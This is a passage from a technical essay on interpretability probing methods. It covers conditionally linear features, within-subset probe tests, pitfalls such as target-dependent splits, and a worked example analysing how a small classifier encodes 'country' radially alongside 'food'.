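Suppose a linear probe tells favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 95% accuracy, and we toss a coin for each review. We put favourable reviews with heads and unfavourable reviews with tails in one subset, and all the other reviews in a second. The activations contain no information about the coin, and a pooled probe reads the toss with only 50% accuracy, but linear probes within the subsets read it with an average accuracy of 95%.

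Several standard checks miss this. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because new reviews with new coin tosses give the same 95%. A probe trained in one subset gives reversed answers in the other, as in Othello. Shuffling the coin labels while keeping the subsets fixed brings the accuracy down to chance, so the result seems to pass a control. The control has to shuffle the labels and then form the subsets again by the same rule. The accuracy then stays at 95%, which shows that the rule produces the result regardless of the labels.

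It would be easy to accidentally condition on a feature that guarantees the probe's success. Suppose a language model answers yes-or-no questions, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations encode the true answer. If a probe can read the answer the model is about to give, then splitting the questions by whether the model answered correctly guarantees that a probe can read the true answer within each subset. The true answer matches the model's answer in one subset and is the opposite in the other. The same result would appear for questions about future coin tosses, whose outcomes the activations can't encode.

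### What three safeguards exclude

One rule is to define the conditioning feature without using the target. This excludes the coin-toss split and the split by correctness, since marking an answer correct requires knowing the true answer. Whose turn it is in Othello is allowed, because it depends on the sequence of play and not on the colour of any particular disc. But a feature can satisfy this rule and still depend on the target. For example, if someone sorted the examples into two files while looking at the target labels, which file an example came from may reveal its label.

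Fixing the conditioning feature in advance deals with a different problem. A researcher who tries hundreds of splits may find one that happens to resemble ag in the sample, and the result then needs a correction for the number of splits tried. Choosing the split beforehand removes that source of error, but it doesn't fix a bad rule. For example, a split by correctness could still give a meaningless result even if the researcher registered it in advance.

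The strongest of the three safeguards requires that a probe can also read the conditioning feature from the same activations, without being given the target. If a probe for b is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs and a probe for g is wrong on a fraction δ, multiplying their outputs predicts a with an error of at most ε + δ. No method can predict a fair coin toss on new data with an error below one half, so if δ is 5%, any probe for the coin-toss split must be wrong at least 45% of the time. When b and g can both be read accurately, the activations must contain enough information to predict the target accurately.

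Many genuine but uninteresting cases can still pass all three safeguards. If a layer linearly represents 100 independent binary features, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and a linear probe may be able to read the XOR of each pair once one of the two features is held fixed. For example, the target could be "the review is favourable XOR it mentions a weekday". In language models, a pooled probe can often read such XORs too, so not all of them would meet the definition. Passing the safeguards shows that the target can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

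A probe can also score highly on the conditioning feature because other features predict it. Baldwin trained a version of Othello-GPT on games in which players favoured one corner of the board, and a linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games, presumably because discs gathered in one corner reveal the preference. Only the six-point difference suggests that the first network learned something specific about players.

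### Many subsets and unrestricted maps

Conditioning on a feature with many values can have the same effect as cutting the ring into small pieces. Across a piece of width L, a boundary that curves like a circle of radius R departs from a straight line by about L²/(8R). With a radius of 10, the departure is 0.2 for a width of 4 and 0.05 for a width of 2. Once the departure is small compared with the spread of the activations, linear probes will do well in every piece.

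The topic of a text or its first word could act as such a partition if texts with the same topic or first word have similar activations. To check for this, one can cluster the activations without labels, using as many clusters as there are topics or first words, and train a probe on each cluster. If these probes work as well as probes trained on each topic, the result is little evidence that topic itself matters.

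As the number of subsets grows, a collection of subset probes approaches an unrestricted nonlinear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what such maps can show about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher first picks an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces these coordinates with their values from a different input, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement.

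Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always give different activations, that some activation at each layer produces each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers. These assumptions are fairly mild, although Sutter and colleagues note that some can fail.

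In experiments, they went beyond the theorem and found alignments even in networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had a single internal variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. Linear maps aligned it almost perfectly only with the fully trained model, and their accuracy over training roughly followed the model's performance.

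One reply is that a meaningful map should work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible maps on sentences with names that weren't in the training set, accuracy was low, and they agree that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. But in other experiments the maps generalised to unseen test examples of the same kind, even for random networks, so accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough to show that a map is meaningful.

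Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't completely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignment maps can link causally unrelated features so that they look like the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, such a map made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

A two-way split is far less flexible than the maps in these experiments, since it only replaces one linear probe with two. The concern grows with the number of subsets, because each has its own weights and threshold. A claim based on twenty subsets therefore needs stronger evidence of generalisation, such as a test on texts from a new source, than a claim based on two.

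### Practical criteria

The best candidates are features where we have reason to expect the target's direction to reverse. In Othello, swapping the colour of every disc would turn black's legal moves into white's, so a network that represents discs by ownership can use the same computation for both players. Without such an argument, one can look for neurons whose response to the target changes sign between groups of inputs, as Nanda did, and then test the candidate on different data.

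The definition also has to be exact. If the conditioning label is wrong for 5% of inputs, those inputs are put in the subset where the target's direction is reversed, which can lower the subset probes' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. In Othello, using odd and even move numbers instead of the true turn causes these errors after a forced pass.

The conditioning feature should have few values, and each value should be common among both the positives and the negatives. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the conditioning feature is present in 900 of the positives and 100 of the negatives. A pooled probe that reads only the conditioning feature will be 90% accurate, so it can succeed even if the target has no direction of its own. Within each subset, guessing the more common class is also 90% accurate. Discarding examples until each of the four combinations of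 target and conditioning feature has 100 examples solves both problems, but leaves only 400 of the 2,000 examples. A feature that is closer to independent of the target is usually a better choice. If the conditioning feature determines the target, each subset contains only one class, so a probe can't be trained within it.

However, balance and independence don't rule out the coin-toss construction. If half of the reviews are favourable, the construction's split has two equal subsets and is independent of the coin, so the conditioning feature must still be read from the same layer. If a pooled probe trained on the XOR does about as well as the subset probes did on the target, the layer represents the XOR linearly, and a report of the result should include this.

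## Running and reading the within-subset test

The within-subset test compares a linear probe trained on the pooled data with probes trained separately on the subset for each value of the conditioning feature. It then tests each subset probe on the other subset. The steps below assume that the target a and the conditioning feature b are binary, both coded +1 and −1, and that a probe can also read b from the chosen layer.

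### Balancing the four cells

The first step is to discard examples at random until all four combinations of a and b (cells) have the same number of examples, separately in the training set and the test set. This keeps a pooled probe from scoring well just by reading b, and it sets chance accuracy at 50% in every comparison. Weighting the examples so that each cell counts equally has the same effect on the class means and uses more of the data, but the size of the smallest cell still limits the precision of its estimated mean.

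Each group of near-duplicates, such as questions built from one template, should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising them. If the coordinates are rescaled, every probe should use the same means and standard deviations, computed on the whole training set. Rescaling each subset separately would erase the difference between the subsets' averages, which the transfer step needs.

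It is worth fitting the pooled probe once before balancing too. If its AUC falls sharply after balancing, it was probably reading b.

### The pooled probes

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is a sensible pooled linear probe, with the penalty strength chosen on part of the training set. The theorem about equal class means applies directly to it. It also trains on twice as many examples as each subset probe, so a lack of data can't explain why it does worse, if it does. A second version should also take b as an input, to rule out the case where the subsets share a direction and differ only in their thresholds.

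The next step is to fit an MLP probe to the same balanced activations, without giving it b, to test whether the activations alone are enough to predict the target. If the layer contains b and the subset probes work, an MLP with enough data should work too, because it can learn to read b and combine it with the rest. If the MLP stays at chance, it may have trained badly, since XOR patterns are harder to fit than linear ones, so it makes sense to try several widths and random starting points. The other likely explanation is that the split supplied information missing from the activations, as it does when the activation is a single XOR bit.

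### Why one extra input is not enough

In the one-axis example, where b is the sign of h, adding b as a second input puts the positives at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and the negatives at (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Both classes still average (0, 0), so logistic regression gives every input the same score. A weight on b can only shift the threshold between subsets, but here the weight on h has to change sign from one subset to the other.

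The product hb equals 1 for both positives and 2 for both negatives, so the score 1.5 − hb separates them perfectly.

An activation x with many coordinates needs a product for each one. The probe's inputs are then x, b and the vector bx, and its score is

α·x + γ·(bx) + βb + c

When b = +1, the weights on x are α + γ and the constant is c + β. When b = −1, they are α − γ and c − β. Any pair of subset probes can be written this way. If their weight vectors are k₊ and k₋, then α is (k₊ + k₋)/2 and γ is (k₊ − k₋)/2. The total log loss is a sum over examples, and each example belongs to only one subset, so minimising it is the same as fitting the two probes separately.

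A penalty on squared weights preserves this equivalence if it excludes the constants, because |α|² + |γ|² is half of |k₊|² + |k₋|². If b is instead coded as 0 or 1, the penalty applies to one probe's weights and to the difference between the two probes' weights, which pulls the probes towards a shared direction.

Separate probes are more convenient for measuring transfer. The product form is better for a single overall comparison because it tests whether adding bx lowers the held-out loss of a probe that already has x and b.

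### How conditional probing differs

The name "conditional probing" already refers to a different method. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline, such as the identity of a word. The method trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the representation, then subtracts the first probe's score from the second's.

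In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates this with part-of-speech tagging. In a four-word sentence, a probe that sees each word without its context gets three words right and misses "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A hypothetical representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word, so a probe on the representation alone gets one word right. Subtracting the first probe's score from the second's gives −50 points, which makes the representation look useless. A probe given both inputs scores 100%, so the representation adds 25 points.

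Conditional probing found a smaller drop in part-of-speech information between the two context-sensitive layers of ELMo, an older language model, than the usual comparison with a baseline did. The usual comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word alone already provided.

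Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on the joined inputs, without product terms. If the baseline is b in the one-axis example, both probes are at chance, so h appears to add nothing. A more flexible family of probes, which their definition allows, would detect the information. But a positive result doesn't imply that the target's direction changes with the baseline.

### Transfer in both directions

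The transfer test applies each subset's probe, with its weights and threshold fixed, to held-out examples from the other subset. AUC and accuracy are both necessary. In the one-axis example, the probe for the right half can use the score 1.5 − h, where a score above 0 means the target is present. In the left half, this gives 2.5 for the positive example at −1 and 3.5 for the negative example at −2. The probe classifies both as present, so its accuracy is 50%, which looks like chance. But the negative example always scores higher, so the AUC is 0.

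Accuracy can also be 50% when the direction transfers perfectly. In the earlier example of shifted thresholds, the positives are at 1 and 11 and the negatives are at 0 and 10. A probe trained on the low pair, with a threshold at 0.5, classifies both 10 and 11 as positive, so its accuracy on the high pair is 50%, but its AUC is 1. A probe with no useful information about the second subset also has an accuracy of 50%, but its AUC is 0.5. Only the AUC distinguishes these cases. Comparing it with the accuracy shows whether the threshold also transfers.

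With round clusters of equal spread σ, the four-means formula predicts the transfer AUC. A probe trained where b = +1 points along u + w, and the classes in the other subset differ by 2(u − w), so the transfer AUC is

Φ(√2(|u|² − |w|²) / (σ|u + w|))

It is above 0.5 when u is longer than w and below 0.5 when w is longer. With u and w at right angles and σ = 1, it is about 0.02 when u has length 0.1 and w has length 1.5, 0.5 when both have length 1.5, and 0.03 when u has length 1.5 and w has length 2.5. In the last case, a pooled probe can reach 0.98 because u is large compared with the spread. A reversed ranking therefore establishes conditional linearity only if the pooled probe also fails.

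Measuring transfer both ways also helps avoid mistaking a weak signal for a difference in direction. Suppose u and w point the same way, with lengths 1 and 0.9 and σ = 1. The probe from the first subset has an AUC of only 0.56 in the second, but so does the second subset's own probe, because the target is barely readable there. A well-estimated probe from the second subset has an AUC above 0.99 in the first. Each transfer score should therefore be compared with the score of the destination subset's own probe.

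### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists have developed a similar test for brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained two monkeys to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied.

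Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two regions of the prefrontal cortex, and tested all 35 divisions with linear classifiers.

An ordinary test uses different trials from the same eight conditions to train and score a classifier. For cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), Bernardi and colleagues trained the classifier on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over every choice of held-out conditions. With only two binary features, this becomes the transfer test described above, which trains where b has one value and tests where it has the other. But average accuracy can hide a reversed ranking, so the within-subset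 test should keep the AUC for each direction.

In the 900 milliseconds starting just after an image appeared, the ordinary classifier read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, while CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before neurons began responding to the image, ordinary accuracy was again about 90% and CCGP was about 80%. One classifier trained on all the conditions could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the context wasn't conditionally linear there, but it had no direction that carried over to new conditions.

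The researchers moved the clusters for the eight conditions to random positions, keeping the noise around each one, to find the range of CCGP expected by chance. Randomly placed clusters usually remain easy to decode, so this control isolates the effect of their arrangement, whereas shuffling the labels would also have destroyed the decodability.

They also checked the measures on an artificial neural network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. In its last hidden layer, a linear classifier could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. Only the two splits the network was trained on had a CCGP above the range expected by chance.

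The evidence linking this geometry to behaviour is less clear. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for the context fell significantly, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each prefrontal region. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, but its estimates were about three times as noisy as those for CCGP, so these results don't show that CCGP falls more than ordinary accuracy when the monkeys make mistakes.

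The same feature can also be represented differently in different brains. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes one monkey in which a task rule was decodable but had chance-level CCGP shortly after a cue, and another in which the rule had the highest CCGP of any variable. The study suggests the two animals used different strategies. Similarly, a finding about one network may not hold in another trained on the same task.

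### New combinations of features

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied whether image classifiers can recognise combinations absent from their training data, such as a blue square after seeing blue circles and red squares, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They took two concepts, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, and trained on a set of combinations in which each value appears k times. With n = 10 and k = 2, the training set covers 20 of the 100 combinations, and the other 80 form the test set.

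A representation is linearly factored if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for each of its values. For two binary features, this means w is zero in the four-means formula. The step from red circle to red square is then the same as the step from blue circle to blue square, so three of these combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is linearly factored, two combinations for each value are enough for perfect generalisation.

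More training images of the same combinations didn't improve generalisation in their experiments, but a greater variety of combinations did. As variety increased, the networks relied first on spurious features, then on features that distinguished the concepts but weren't linearly factored, and finally on linearly factored ones. *Beyond Decodability*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers that shares its title with the 2026 work on grammatical category, reports that networks trained from scratch often have decodable features but fail on new combinations because they lack linear structure. Large pretrained models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

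Uselis and colleagues selected the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations. This favours the networks, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes. The experiments with networks trained from scratch restrict the network's training data as well as the probe's, whereas the within-subset test restricts only the probe's. A network trained on all four cells may still have a large w.

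Kutluozen and Internò also recommend training a probe under one condition and testing it under another, but in their simulation a probe on a sufficiently wide random network transferred almost as well as one on a trained network. They treat transfer as a necessary condition, so poor transfer counts against a simple linear structure, but good transfer doesn't establish that the network learned one.

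### Comparing the directions

The last measurement is the angle between the subset directions. Two cosines are useful here, one between the two probes' weight vectors and one between the two vectors that run from the negatives' mean to the positives' mean. The weights depend on the spread of the clusters, while the mean differences show u + w and u − w directly. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

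Noise pulls both cosines towards zero. Comparing the directions of two probes trained on separate halves of one subset shows by how much. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. A cosine of −0.3 could therefore be a real reversal weakened by noise, especially if two probes from the same subset have a cosine of only 0.3.

The parallelism score of Bernardi and colleagues extends this comparison to more conditions. It pairs each of the four conditions in one group with a different condition in the other, takes the direction between the means of each pair, and averages the cosines between these directions. The score is the largest average across the 24 possible ways to match the conditions. It requires no classifier, but it doesn't account for noise, so a high score doesn't guarantee good transfer.

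Taking the largest value made sense for the monkey data because the researchers didn't want to assume which conditions belonged together. In the within-subset test, the conditioning feature determines the pairs. The alternative pairing would compare u + v with u − v, which gives no information about w.

### What each outcome means

The table applies when the cells are balanced and there is enough data to estimate each probe well. "High" and "low" refer to AUC on held-out examples, and "low" means close to 0.5 except in the threshold case.

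| Pooled linear probe | Within subsets | Transfer AUC | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | One direction works in both subsets |
| High | High | Near 0.5 or lower | The direction changes, but a shared component is large enough for a pooled probe |
| Low | High | Near 0 | Conditional linearity in its clearest form |
| Low | High | High | The thresholds shift; adding b to the pooled probe should help |
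| Low | High | Near 0.5 | Unusual with two subsets; check for overfitting or very different spreads |
| Low | Low | Near 0.5 | No linear signal, even with this split |
| High before balancing, low after | Low | Near 0.5 | The pooled probe was reading b |

The fifth outcome is unusual because, when u is zero, a probe trained on one subset should tend to rank the other subset's examples in reverse. Small samples can hide this reversal, because a probe that has mostly memorised noise performs at chance on the other subset.

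In the sixth case, if the MLP probe succeeds, the target may be nonlinear within the subsets, like the ring, or it may be linear within subsets defined by another feature. If the MLP probe also fails, the experiment gives no evidence about whether the layer contains the target.

If a pooled probe succeeds on balanced data but both subset probes fail, the cause is usually too little data. The pooled mean difference is the average of the two subset mean differences, so at least one subset difference must be as long as the pooled one or longer.

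### When the pooled probe was reading a confounder

The last row of the table shows the opposite of conditional linearity, where a probe works on the pooled data but not within subsets. Suppose most of the favourable reviews come from one website and most of the unfavourable ones from another, and the layer encodes the website but not the opinion. A pooled probe then appears to read the opinion because it can use the website. Within each website that signal is constant, so the probe's score drops to chance. In the four-means formula, u and w are both zero, and the pooled signal comes entirely from (p − q)·v.

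*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like such a case. The researchers gave 750 questions to the language model Qwen3-14B, 250 from each of three benchmarks. They labelled the benchmarks as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, where abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used linear regression to remove whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from task format.

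This conclusion is too strong. All the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive questions from another and all the abductive questions from a third, so labelling questions by benchmark is the same as labelling them by reasoning type. Regressing out the benchmark makes the average activation nearly equal across the three types, so a linear probe will fail even if the model represents reasoning type perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length.

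In another check, they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options. The probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't explain that result. Differences in vocabulary or subject matter could still explain it, since one benchmark contains logic problems and the other science questions.

The within-subset test can't settle the question with these data, because each of the three benchmarks contains only one of the three types of reasoning. It would need benchmarks that each include several types of reasoning in the same format. If a pooled probe still worked after balancing and a probe trained on one benchmark transferred to another, the benchmark could no longer explain the result. The 100% accuracy shows that the probe can tell the three sets of questions apart, but not whether it uses their format, their subject or the reasoning they require.

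## A worked example in a small text classifier

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) provides a network that is small enough to examine in detail and has a conditionally linear feature at one layer. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the network to detect eight features of short texts. It told entrants that, after a particular layer, seven of the features each had a single direction and one did not, and asked them to find the exception and explain its geometry. More than 100 people sent in correct answers, and some published their analyses. Most of the figures below come from those analyses, which haven't been peer reviewed. The participants used different probes and scores, so their numbers differ slightly, but they agree on which feature is the exception and roughly how the layer encodes it.

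### The network and the missing feature

The network begins with MiniLM, a small pretrained language model that turns each text into 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP then turns these into eight probabilities, one for each feature. Seven of the features are whether the text contains a number, a question, or a mention of a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. The eighth is the text's sentiment. "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food. The network gets each feature right at least about 95% of the time. The puzzle concerns the activations of a 64-neuron hidden layer after its ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

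One participant trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each feature at this layer. For seven features, both probes had AUCs between 0.995 and 1.000. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987. Two other participants measured accuracy instead. Their linear probes for country were 44.5% and 43% accurate, while the network itself was about 96% accurate. Scores a little below 50% can arise when a probe is fitted to a finite sample with nearly equal class means, so they aren't evidence that flipping the probe's predictions would work.

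### One axis for two features

The participant who reported the AUCs tried simple explanations first. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean was only 49.5% accurate, although it should work if country texts formed one compact cluster. The length of the activation vector was more informative. Country texts tended to have shorter vectors, and ranking texts by vector length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79. Distance from the centre therefore mattered, but apparently more in some directions than in others.

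To find those directions, the participant fitted a quadratic probe, which is a logistic regression that also receives the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates. Using only the eight directions in which the activations varied most, the probe reached an AUC of 0.973. Rotating the axes of such a probe can always remove the products between different coordinates, leaving only the squares. The coefficient on each square then shows how much distance along that axis matters. The largest coefficient, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. It is negative, so the score for country falls as a text moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. This axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

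The axis was close to the direction of the linear probe for food, with a cosine of 0.87. No other feature's probe had an absolute cosine above 0.4 with the axis. On its own, the squared projection onto the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976.

A text's side of zero on this axis therefore indicates whether it mentions food, and its distance from zero indicates whether it mentions a country. From left to right, the order is:

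1. neither food nor country
2. country but no food
3. both
4. food but no country

This arrangement matches the earlier one-axis example, which had clusters at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Mentioning a country moves a text to the right if it doesn't mention food and to the left if it does, and the two shifts cancel in the pooled means. The arrangement also puts country texts closer to the food probe's threshold, so the probe should give them less extreme scores.

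Another participant tested the reversal directly. They found the axis that separates country from non-country texts when food is held fixed, projected all the activations onto it, and multiplied each projection by +1 for food texts and −1 for the rest. A linear probe's accuracy on country rose from 43% to 93%. The same multiplication separated the classes in the one-axis example. If country had pointed the same way in both groups, flipping the sign in one would have mixed the classes.

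The 93% comes from a single axis shared by both subsets. A separate probe trained on each subset would probably do at least as well, because each probe could have its own direction and threshold.

Food also meets the main criteria for a conditioning feature. It has only two values, it can be labeled without knowing whether the text mentions a country, and a linear probe reads it from the same layer with an AUC of 0.996. In one set of 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of food and country had between 365 and 386 examples, so they were almost balanced without any texts being discarded.

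### Is country an XOR?

The participant who multiplied by the food sign described country as an XOR with food. The participant who fitted the quadratic probe concluded that country is not a Boolean combination of the other features. These claims are compatible because the first is about the activations and the second is about the labels.

The food and country labels agree in 733 of the 1,500 texts, or 48.9%. Whether a text mentions food is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it mentions a country, so the network has to detect country mentions separately.

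The product appears in the activation coordinate. With country as a and food as b, both coded +1 and −1, the position on the axis in the one-axis example is

h = 1.5b − 0.5ab

The first term puts food texts on the right and other texts on the left. The second moves a text slightly left when its country and food labels agree, and slightly right when they differ. Multiplying this small shift by b recovers country. So the XOR relates country, food and a position in activation space, which isn't one of the network's eight labels. Searching the other labels for a formula that gives country would therefore miss this relationship.

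In Othello-GPT, relabelling the data from colour to ownership made a pooled linear probe work. Relabelling the data here with "country XOR food" doesn't, because the new labels alternate along the single axis at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a linear probe can reach an AUC of at most 0.75. If food also had a second direction in the layer, the probe could do better by subtracting the 1.5b term to leave only the product. Without that second direction, "distance from zero on the food axis" is a simpler description than XOR.

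### The same layer in two dimensions

In a third analysis, a participant described the layer as a bullseye. They first plotted the directions of greatest variance and got a shapeless blob, because those directions reflect all eight features, not country in particular. They then trained probes that linearly compressed the 64 coordinates into a few numbers and predicted country from those numbers with a small nonlinear network. Accuracy was 97.3% with two numbers and 94.7% with one, compared with 96.7% for a probe that used all 64 coordinates.

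In the resulting plane, country texts form four small clusters near the centre and the other texts lie further out. Direction from the centre encodes food and sentiment, and distance encodes country. A probe using only direction read food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. The one-axis account projects the same plane onto a line, which explains why a single number does nearly as well as two.

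Splitting by food works here because a text's angle depends on both food and sentiment, whereas splitting the earlier ring by an unrelated feature didn't help. Holding food fixed leaves only the texts on one side of the centre, where a straight line can separate the inner and outer clusters.

Food may not be the only conditioning feature that works. Suppose the clusters lie along four lines that run from the centre at 30° above and below the food axis, with country texts at distance 1, other texts at distance 2, and a spread of 0.25 around each cluster. Splitting by food leaves a gap of 0.87 between the classes along the food axis, for an AUC of 0.99. Splitting by sentiment leaves a gap of 0.5 in the perpendicular direction, for an AUC of 0.92. As these illustrative numbers show, a successful split doesn't identify the one correct conditioning feature, so it is worth comparing several plausible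 candidates on new data.

### How the linear signal disappears and returns

Country is conditionally linear only at the puzzle layer. One participant's linear probes read it with 99% accuracy one layer earlier, 43% at the puzzle layer and 96% one layer later.

The participant who found the bullseye traced the loss of linear readability to the ReLU. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe could still read country well, and almost all of that signal was in 53 neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text. A probe on those 53 neurons was 98.1% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a probe on the other 11. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which removes the linear signal. The bullseye was also present before the ReLU, where distance from its centre predicted country with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% after it. The values before the ReLU are a linear function of the previous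 layer's output, so that output must already have encoded country both linearly and radially.

The next layer rebuilds the linear signal. Each of its 16 most important neurons for country is inactive on one side of a line across the plane and increasingly active further out on the other side. The active sides face different directions, so the sum of the neurons approximates distance from the centre. On a single axis, two neurons would be enough, as in the MLP probe for the four-cluster picture.

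Removing a linear copy of a feature and rebuilding it one layer later has no obvious benefit for the task, so BlueDot probably built the network to behave this way. BlueDot introduces the puzzle by contrasting its network with most others, which it says represent features linearly. The participant who traced the ReLU suspected adversarial training, which penalises a network whenever a linear probe can read a chosen feature from a chosen layer. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a…*, an essay by another participant, provides some indirect evidence. It describes a similar network trained on the eight-feature task alone, with no pressure to hide anything, although three of the layer's 64 channels had to follow a fixed geometric form. A linear probe still read country from that layer with an AUC of 0.9996.

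The puzzle therefore can't be used to estimate how often conditional linearity arises in networks that nobody designed to have it. It also can't be used to estimate how often the within-subset test gives false alarms, because entrants knew in advance that exactly one feature at a named layer was nonlinear. It is more useful as a known positive case. Anyone implementing the test can run it on this network first, with country as the target and food as the conditioning feature, and check that it finds the reversal.

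### Whether the network uses the geometry

The bullseye came from a probe, so the later layers might have relied on something else. To check, the participant moved each text's activation towards or away from the centre of the plane, keeping its angle and the other 62 dimensions fixed, then ran the rest of the network on the result. Moving texts without a country inward changed the network's country prediction in 82.1% of cases. Moving texts with a country outward changed it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

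The inward edits may have worked less often because the network's boundary is an ellipse rather than a circle, so activations at the same distance from the centre can fall inside it in one direction and outside it in another. The participant found this shape by placing activations at many positions across the plane and checking where the network predicted "country", which it did inside the ellipse.

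A separate check used gradients, which require neither a probe nor labels. For each text, the gradient of the network's country output gives the direction in the 64-dimensional space that changes that output fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they span overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. If the overlap is a root-mean-square cosine, which would explain the value for random planes, the two planes typically differ by about 40°.

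Even so, the probe's plane seems to contain the information the network uses to classify country. Replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position reduced the network's accuracy on country to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. The later layers therefore couldn't recover country from the other 62 dimensions. Those dimensions might still contain some information about country, and testing this would require training new probes on them.

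### A signed intervention test

The radial edits push different texts in different directions, so they require already knowing the geometry. A more general test adds one fixed vector to every activation and measures the effect on the target separately in each subset. If the network uses a feature whose direction reverses between subsets, the same edit should make the target more likely in one subset and less likely in the other. For an ordinary linear feature, the edit should make the target more likely in both subsets or less likely in both.

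We can use the one-axis example to predict what the edit will do. Suppose the network's score for country is 1.5 − |h|, where a positive score means it predicts a country, and the edit adds 0.8 to h.

| Text | h before | h after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No food, no country | −2 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| No food, country | −1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Food, country | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
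| Food, no country | 2 | 2.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The score rises by 0.8 for both kinds of text without food and falls by 0.8 for both kinds with food. The average change over all four is zero, so someone who looked only at that average would conclude that the edit had no effect. Measuring the change in the score is also better than counting changed predictions. All four scores in the table move, but only two predictions change, because the other two texts were already on the side towards which the edit pushed them.

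The radial results strongly suggest that the puzzle network would pass this test. Outward edits move food texts right and other texts left, on average, yet they removed the country prediction 99.2% of the time across both groups. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the rate in each must be at least about 98%. A leftward move must therefore usually remove the prediction in texts without food. By the same reasoning, inward edits, which move food texts left, must have added the prediction in at least about 63% of the food texts that lacked a country.

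To run the test on another network, one can compute the vector from the mean activation of the negatives to that of the positives in one subset's training data, then add a fraction of it to held-out activations from both subsets. Subtracting the same vector should reverse the effect in each subset. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how large an effect an arbitrary disturbance of that size produces.

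The edit must also be small enough not to change the conditioning feature. Adding 3 to h would move a text from −2 to 1, changing both its food reading and its country reading. This risk is greatest when both features share an axis, as they do here. When the target's reversing direction is at right angles to the conditioning feature's direction, as in the four-cluster picture, the edit shouldn't affect the conditioning feature. In either case, the experimenter can check by comparing the network's output for the conditioning feature before and after the edit, or a probe's output if the network has none for that feature.

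## Overfitting when each subset is small

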